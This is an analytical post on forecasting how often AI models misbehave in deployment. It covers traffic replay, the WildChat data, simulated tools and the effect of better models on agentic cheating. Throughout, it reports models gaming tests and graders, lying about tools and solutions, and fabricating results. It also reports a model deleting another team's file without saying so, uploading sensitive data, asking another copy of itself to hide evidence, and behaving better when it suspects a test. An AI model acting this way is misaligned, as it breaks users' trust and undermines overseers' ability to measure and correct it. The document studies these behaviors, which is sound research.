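The method was applied to about 1.3 million conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four GPT-5 models. The sample excluded Codex, the API and business accounts, so this tests only how well older chats predict newer ones.

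Within that range, the forecasts were fairly accurate. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 times.

The simulation was much better than adversarially selected prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. For the 13 larger changes in disallowed content mentioned earlier, the simulation got the direction right in 12 cases and the selected prompts in seven. Williams and colleagues list the simulation's one miss as sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. When they included cases with little change, the simulation's advantage was smaller, with 20 of 27 correct compared with 16 for the selected prompts.

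The simulation predicted the size of GPT-5.4's rates better than the selected prompts did in six of nine categories. The researchers don't regard this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. They had registered their hypotheses before the release. After the release, but before looking at the real rates, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts.

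The simulation's average score was no better than that of a much simpler method, which was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories. These included eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only three of the other nine. The table gives the factor by which each method missed for the behaviors most relevant here, where 1.0 is a perfect forecast.

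| Behavior of GPT-5.4 | Reusing GPT-5.2's rate | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented completion | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Claimed background work | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Lying about tools | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 3.2 | 21 |

The method did best at predicting how often the model would lie about tools. That rate more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation's forecast was almost exactly right. But the simulation also predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in its browser while appearing to search. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate tripled to 35.2. An error that large could mislead a company deciding whether to release a model, and the researchers acknowledge that it limits how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

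### Changed prompts or imperfect replay

If outdated traffic were the main weakness of such forecasts, changes in what users ask should cause the largest errors. Williams and colleagues tested this by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from GPT-5.2's time and one from GPT-5.4's.

The two simulated rates use the same model and replay software, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. When the simulation uses GPT-5.4's own conversations, any remaining difference from its real rate comes from the replay. The replay caused most of the large errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

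This is the strongest evidence against the idea that old traffic quickly becomes useless. The researchers suspect that the main fault in the replay was a sampling setup that differed from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Tools also made replay harder, because a search run today may not return what it returned when the user asked. Both are engineering problems unrelated to a shift toward agents.

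But the test could not have detected such a shift. The two sets of conversations were only a few months apart, the first from December and January and the second from March, and both left out Codex. When a programmer gives Codex a job they used to do by pasting code into ChatGPT, the task disappears from the sample. So the finding covers gradual change within chat, but gives little evidence about what happens when work moves to another product.

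Rates also seem to change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each model's time in use. For the median category, rates varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although for the categories that varied most, the change of model mattered more. Changing traffic could explain the weekly variation, but so could OpenAI's adjustments to the models' standing instructions and other settings during those weeks, and the data don't separate the two.

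The researchers say that new products, new outside tools, world events and seasonal habits can make past traffic unrepresentative. They also warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. ChatGPT users in January and March asked the same kind of assistant for much the same kinds of help, but an agent that can work overnight or spend a user's money gets assignments that nobody would have given a chatbot.

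### Forecasts from chats of 2023 and 2024

A harder test of old traffic uses WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that volunteers contributed between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. If accurate forecasts depended heavily on recent traffic, forecasts of a 2026 model's behavior based on WildChat should be very inaccurate.

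Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the results with the models' real rates in ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic, and most categories were within a factor of three. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The WildChat conversations were at least two years older than the ChatGPT traffic and came from a different group of users, which made the forecasts less accurate but still useful.

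Sheahan and Carroll found that old chats can also be used to rank models from different companies. They had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misconduct. The two tests ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why such different tests agree so closely. The WildChat test may detect a tendency that also appears in high-stakes situations, or both tests may mostly reflect common faults such as poor handling of uncertainty.

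WildChat was least accurate on the behaviors closest to agentic work. Sheahan and Carroll marked six of their 19 categories, the six in the table above, as most relevant to agents. They report that "raw multiplicative errors" were about 37 times larger in these six than in the other 13.

That number is hard to interpret because they don't define "raw". It can't mean that forecasts in these categories were typically off by a factor of 37 or more, since 95% of all WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They also report a significant difference on a second measure, which scores how improbable the real counts would be if the forecast were right. But this measure gives more weight to common behaviors. If two forecasts are both half the real rate, the penalty is 25 times as large for a behavior that occurs 250 times in 100,000 replies as for one that occurs 10 times.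 Several of the six categories are among the most common that OpenAI tracks, which may account for part of the difference.

The direction of the result is still plausible, because WildChat's short conversations contain little of the tool use and long-running work in which these behaviors arise. Imperfect replay may also have contributed to the result, since calculator hacking is one of the six behaviors and the simulation missed it badly even with recent conversations.

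Even for these six categories, the real rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much rarer than in Codex, so the experiment shows only that old chats are poor predictors of agent-like behavior in newer chats. The error could be much larger if WildChat were used to predict how often a coding agent misreports its work, but neither study measured this.

### Recent samples and better shares

The simplest remedy is to use newer conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent data might have worked better.

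How much recent data helps depends on how suddenly use changes. Suppose that in the invented example the agentic share rises steadily from 5% to 40% over a year, and that the model misbehaves in 1% of agentic tasks and 0.1% of chats throughout. At the end of the year the true rate is 0.46%. A sample from two months earlier would have an agentic share of about 34% and give a rate of 0.41%, a smaller error than is typical of OpenAI's forecasts. A year-old sample would give 0.145%, which is too low by a factor of three. A company that keeps refreshing its data can manage gradual growth in agents, but recent data can't help with a product that launches next month.

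A forecaster can also keep the rates for chat and agents separate and combine them only at the end. In the same example, the overall rate would be 0.28% at an agentic share of 20%, 0.46% at 40% and 0.64% at 60%. Publishing all three would let readers choose the share they think likely and see how much the forecast depends on it. This works only if someone has measured the agentic rate on suitable tasks, which can't be done with a sample of chats.

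Measuring very rare behavior requires a different kind of sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, which applies the reweighting formula to sample design. The same approach could supply enough agent runs to avoid the enormous weights in the earlier example. Williams and colleagues point out that the approach would still fail if a new ability creates a risk that old conversations don't bring out.

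### Public data on agents

Researchers outside the large companies can't see private traffic, so they depend on public collections. Sheahan and Carroll call for collections of long sessions that involve tool use, and for companies to check them against private data, as OpenAI did with WildChat.

SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions, is a start because it has the long runs and tool results that WildChat lacks. But it covers only programming, and Zhang found a gap between its sessions and Transluce's, which suggests that forecasts from one group of developers may not hold for another. WildChat had similar faults and was still useful, but we know that only because OpenAI could compare it with real ChatGPT rates. A public collection of agent sessions would need the same check.

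Such sessions are also harder to replay than chats. A chat can continue from its text alone, while a coding agent's next step depends on the files, installed packages and network services that existed at the time.

### Replaying agent runs with simulated tools

OpenAI has tried to solve this problem with its own employees' Codex traffic. An unreleased model acting on live systems could leak data or delete files during a test meant to predict such harm, so Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools. When the agent ran a command, the second model wrote the response the command would probably have produced.

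A model does this badly without more information. The researchers gave it the record of the original run so that it could return the same result for the same command and reproduce any failures. They also gave it a database of past tool calls and their results, read-only access to network services, and a copy of the code from that time, in which it could actually run some commands.

OpenAI tested the setup on about 120,000 runs. Another model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all the extra help. A rate of 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic, its misbehavior rates were close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the margin of error.

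This is good evidence that a company can replay agentic work realistically enough to estimate rates from it. It also weakens the argument that forecasts must get worse as agents spread, because a company that samples its agent traffic directly doesn't need to extrapolate from chat. But a model replaying its own runs is the easiest case to simulate, since it tends to issue commands whose results are already on record. When a new model acts differently, the simulator has fewer recorded results to use. For example, the persistent model that OpenAI had to pause would have kept going just where earlier models gave up, so their records would not have covered what it did next.

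A later replay shows that simulations can become less realistic as models change. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original runs, so part of the difference may reflect how readily Astra mentions tests. If the replay itself made Astra more likely to reason that it was being tested, the forecast could be too high or too low.

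Both replays used work by OpenAI's employees, and OpenAI cautions that the Astra results don't directly measure safety outside the company. A similar forecast for public use would require a sample of customers' agent runs and the state of their files, which customers may be unwilling to share. The sample would also include only tasks that people had trusted to an earlier agent.

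## Whether better-behaved models cancel the effect

Developers try to make each new model misbehave less, so the overall rate of misbehavior could stay flat or fall even if the shift to agents makes triggers more common. This is the most serious objection to the claim that the shift will raise the rate. Its strength depends on how quickly models improve relative to the growth of agentic use.

### How much better models would have to be

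In the invented example, a model misbehaves in 2% of agentic tasks and 0.1% of chats, which gives an overall rate of 0.195% when 5% of use is agentic. If the agentic share grows to w and the chat rate doesn't change, the overall rate stays at 0.195% only if the agentic rate falls to

break-even agentic rate = (0.195% − (1 − w) × 0.1%) / w

At a 40% share, this comes to 0.34%, so agents would have to misbehave about a sixth as often as before. Halving the agentic rate, as in the earlier split between mix and behavior, would be far from enough.

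| Agentic share of use | Break-even agentic rate | Required improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05% | 1.9-fold |
| 20% | 0.58% | 3.5-fold |
| 40% | 0.34% | 5.9-fold |
| 60% | 0.26% | 7.7-fold |
| 80% | 0.22% | 9.1-fold |

The required improvement grows more slowly as agents' share of use rises. It would be only about tenfold even if all use became agentic, so an improvement of that size would cancel any shift toward agents. Less improvement is needed if the same training also makes models more honest in chat. If the rates in chat and agentic use fell by the same factor, a 4.4-fold improvement would be enough when agents account for 40% of use.

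If models improve only enough to keep the share of tasks that go wrong constant, doubling the total number of tasks would still double the number that go wrong.

### Large differences between current models

Some recent models cheat rarely enough in tests to make the objection plausible. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and scored each model by its average cheating rate. It keeps the scenarios private so developers can't train on them.

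Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, so it is somewhat broader than reward hacking. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

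| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 3.4 times less often than Opus 5. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the true improvement could be anywhere from about twofold to twelvefold, even before allowing for uncertainty about Opus 5. Gemini 4 models cheated between 3 and 8 times less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper line. Improvements of roughly the required size are therefore possible within about a generation.

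If every scenario gives the agent some opportunity to cheat, these figures are closer to response rates than to rates for agentic work as a whole. The invented example has a trigger in 10% of agentic tasks, so a 3.4% response rate would break even at a 40% share. Both GPT-6.2 models in the table are below that rate, and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are slightly above it. The real trigger frequency is unknown, so this comparison doesn't show that any model has passed the real break-even point.

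There are also only 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, almost exactly the score of the two newest Claude models. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to triggers that the scenarios leave out.

### The overall rate depends on which models people use

With differences this large, the agentic rate can change because people switch models. It can also stay the same when most of the work moves to a much better model. Suppose everyone did their agentic work with Opus 5, which cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs. Three-quarters of the work then moves to Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1%, and a quarter moves to a cheaper model. Faisal reports that the four models in the test whose weights anyone can download cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. If the cheaper model is the worst of these, the new average is 0.75 × 4.1%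 + 0.25 × 44.1%, which is still 14.1%.

Price gives people a reason to make such a switch, because agents generate a lot of text. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so a run that produces 100,000 tokens costs $4 for the output alone. A company that runs thousands of agents may choose a cheaper model for most of them.

To estimate the public rate, a forecaster would need to know how each model behaves and what share of agentic work it does. Those shares are hard to obtain because each company sees only its own traffic. A developer forecasting the rate for its own model doesn't need those shares, but its forecast leaves out customers who have moved elsewhere.

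### Models don't improve with every release

In June, less than five months before Gray Swan measured GPT-6.2 Astra, METR (2026) tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on software tasks. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated in the same agent setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

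The cheating was common enough to spoil METR's main measurement, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

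METR considers none of these estimates robust. Only five of the 228 tasks in its test suite were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, so the model had cheated in every usable attempt at them. This fits the idea that triggers are most common in long, difficult work.

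OpenAI found a similar deterioration by replaying its employees' coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in 0.251% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. The rate was far higher than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI blamed overeagerness to finish and a tendency to read instructions too permissively.

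The increase didn't appear in AISI's cybersecurity tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat about as often as its two predecessors. According to The Decoder, AISI concludes that training methods, as well as capability, strongly influence cheating. That would help explain the uneven record, since a developer can train away one bad habit while accidentally rewarding another, as Anthropic did when some of its training tasks rewarded guessing passwords.

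METR and Gray Swan used different tasks and instructions, so their results don't show how much OpenAI's models improved between June and November. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Still, projecting the June results for OpenAI's models forward would probably have predicted far more cheating than Gray Swan found, and projecting the November results forward could be just as misleading.

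### Whether low test scores carry over to real use

A model can score well on a test because it cheats less or because it behaves better when it suspects a test. METR raised the second possibility before the low scores appeared. It was partly reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehavior, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI had shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehavior.

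A model's comments about being tested are weak evidence of whether it recognized the test. The safety group Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. As Transformer explains, the model may have recognized fewer tests, or recognized them without mentioning it.

A more direct approach is to tell a model it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a honeypot, an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. Some runs began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

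| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The improvement from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is 1.7-fold without the line and 7.6-fold with it. Someone who saw only the runs with the line would conclude that the model had improved by more than the sixfold needed in the invented example. But if ordinary users got the behavior seen in the runs without the line, the true improvement would be far less than sixfold.

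This result comes from one environment and one added sentence, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The original title described Fable 5.2 as paranoid, but peralice changed it after a reader's comment raised doubts. The added sentence tells the model what the benchmark measures, so it may also have worked as a hint about how to behave. Hsu and Arnesen's agents responded to the stated purpose of a test too.

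The same post reports preliminary results from a larger benchmark of such environments. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating occurred in two environments. Its advantage over Opus 5.5 depends on the test, since Gray Swan gave the two models the same score.

Some of the cheating was also easy to miss. When peralice first skimmed the runs that the grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer reading showed that Fable 5.2 had lied about its solutions, claiming to have used slightly different numbers from those in its code. The difference affected what the code did. Fable 5.2 also exploited a Terminal-Bench task with known flaws after peralice raised the target score to make honest success harder. The post's provisional conclusion is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about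 as much as Opus 5.5 does.

Anthropic's audits suggest that models are becoming more aware of being tested. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge scored it as having done so in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much better or worse this awareness made the model behave. Some of the choices could be harmless, such as pointing out that the situation looks like a test.

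There is reason to expect some gap between how models behave in tests and in use. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, so a model could learn to avoid cheating mainly where a grader seems likely to catch it. Developers also can't assume that a bad habit learned on test-like tasks will stay confined to them. Faisal describes Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

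But tests can also make models look worse than they are, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study, so correcting for test awareness could make a model look better or worse. Measuring successive models on the same sample of real agent tasks would give better evidence than applying a fixed discount to test scores.

### Whether better models get harder tasks

Making models more honest could reduce reward hacking and deception less than expected if people give better models harder work. A model that can reliably finish a four-hour project may get a two-day one next. It would then be unable to finish its work honestly about as often as its predecessor was on shorter projects, so it would still often meet situations that provoke reward hacking and deception.

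Companies promote their strongest models for difficult work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two models as suited to the most daunting technical challenges, and reports that they helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, including more ambitious ones than users would otherwise attempt, but sees little advantage over Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. If users follow this advice, the most capable models will get harder tasks than other models.

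An announcement and a commentator's advice don't show what most people do. The best usage evidence for the argument is the sharp rise in the share of Codex users who send very large requests. But the median turn in Claude Code has stayed short, so a lot of agentic work may not have become more demanding.

Harder tasks also don't necessarily contain more triggers, because what counts is how hard a task is for the model doing it. Anthropic's engineers finished their migrations, so the new models may not have been stuck, even though those projects were difficult for earlier models. A more capable model will meet fewer triggers of this kind if its abilities grow faster than the difficulty of the tasks its users give it. Rogero finds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier paths are blocked, which suggests that being able to do the work removes one reason to cheat.

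Making a model more capable can't remove every trigger. If a password is missing or two tests contradict each other, a stronger model has no additional honest way to succeed, and it may find more ways to succeed dishonestly.

This can change the break-even point substantially. The figures below start from the invented example's 20% response rate and assume that the agentic share grows to 40%.

| Trigger frequency in agentic tasks | Break-even response rate | Required improvement |
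|---|---|---|
| Falls to 5% | 6.8% | 3.0-fold |
| Stays at 10% | 3.4% | 5.9-fold |
| Rises to 20% | 1.7% | 11.9-fold |

If users' ambitions grew enough to double the trigger frequency, a model would have to become about twelve times less likely to misbehave when it met a trigger. If the model's growing abilities halved the frequency instead, a threefold reduction in that likelihood would be enough.

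Benchmarks with fixed tasks can't show which of these is happening. The same tasks become easier as models improve, so newer models may cheat less simply because they can succeed honestly. To separate honesty from ability, researchers could give each model tasks that it can complete honestly about half the time, so stronger models would get harder tasks. If the newer models still cheated less, more ambitious assignments alone would not return cheating to its old rates.
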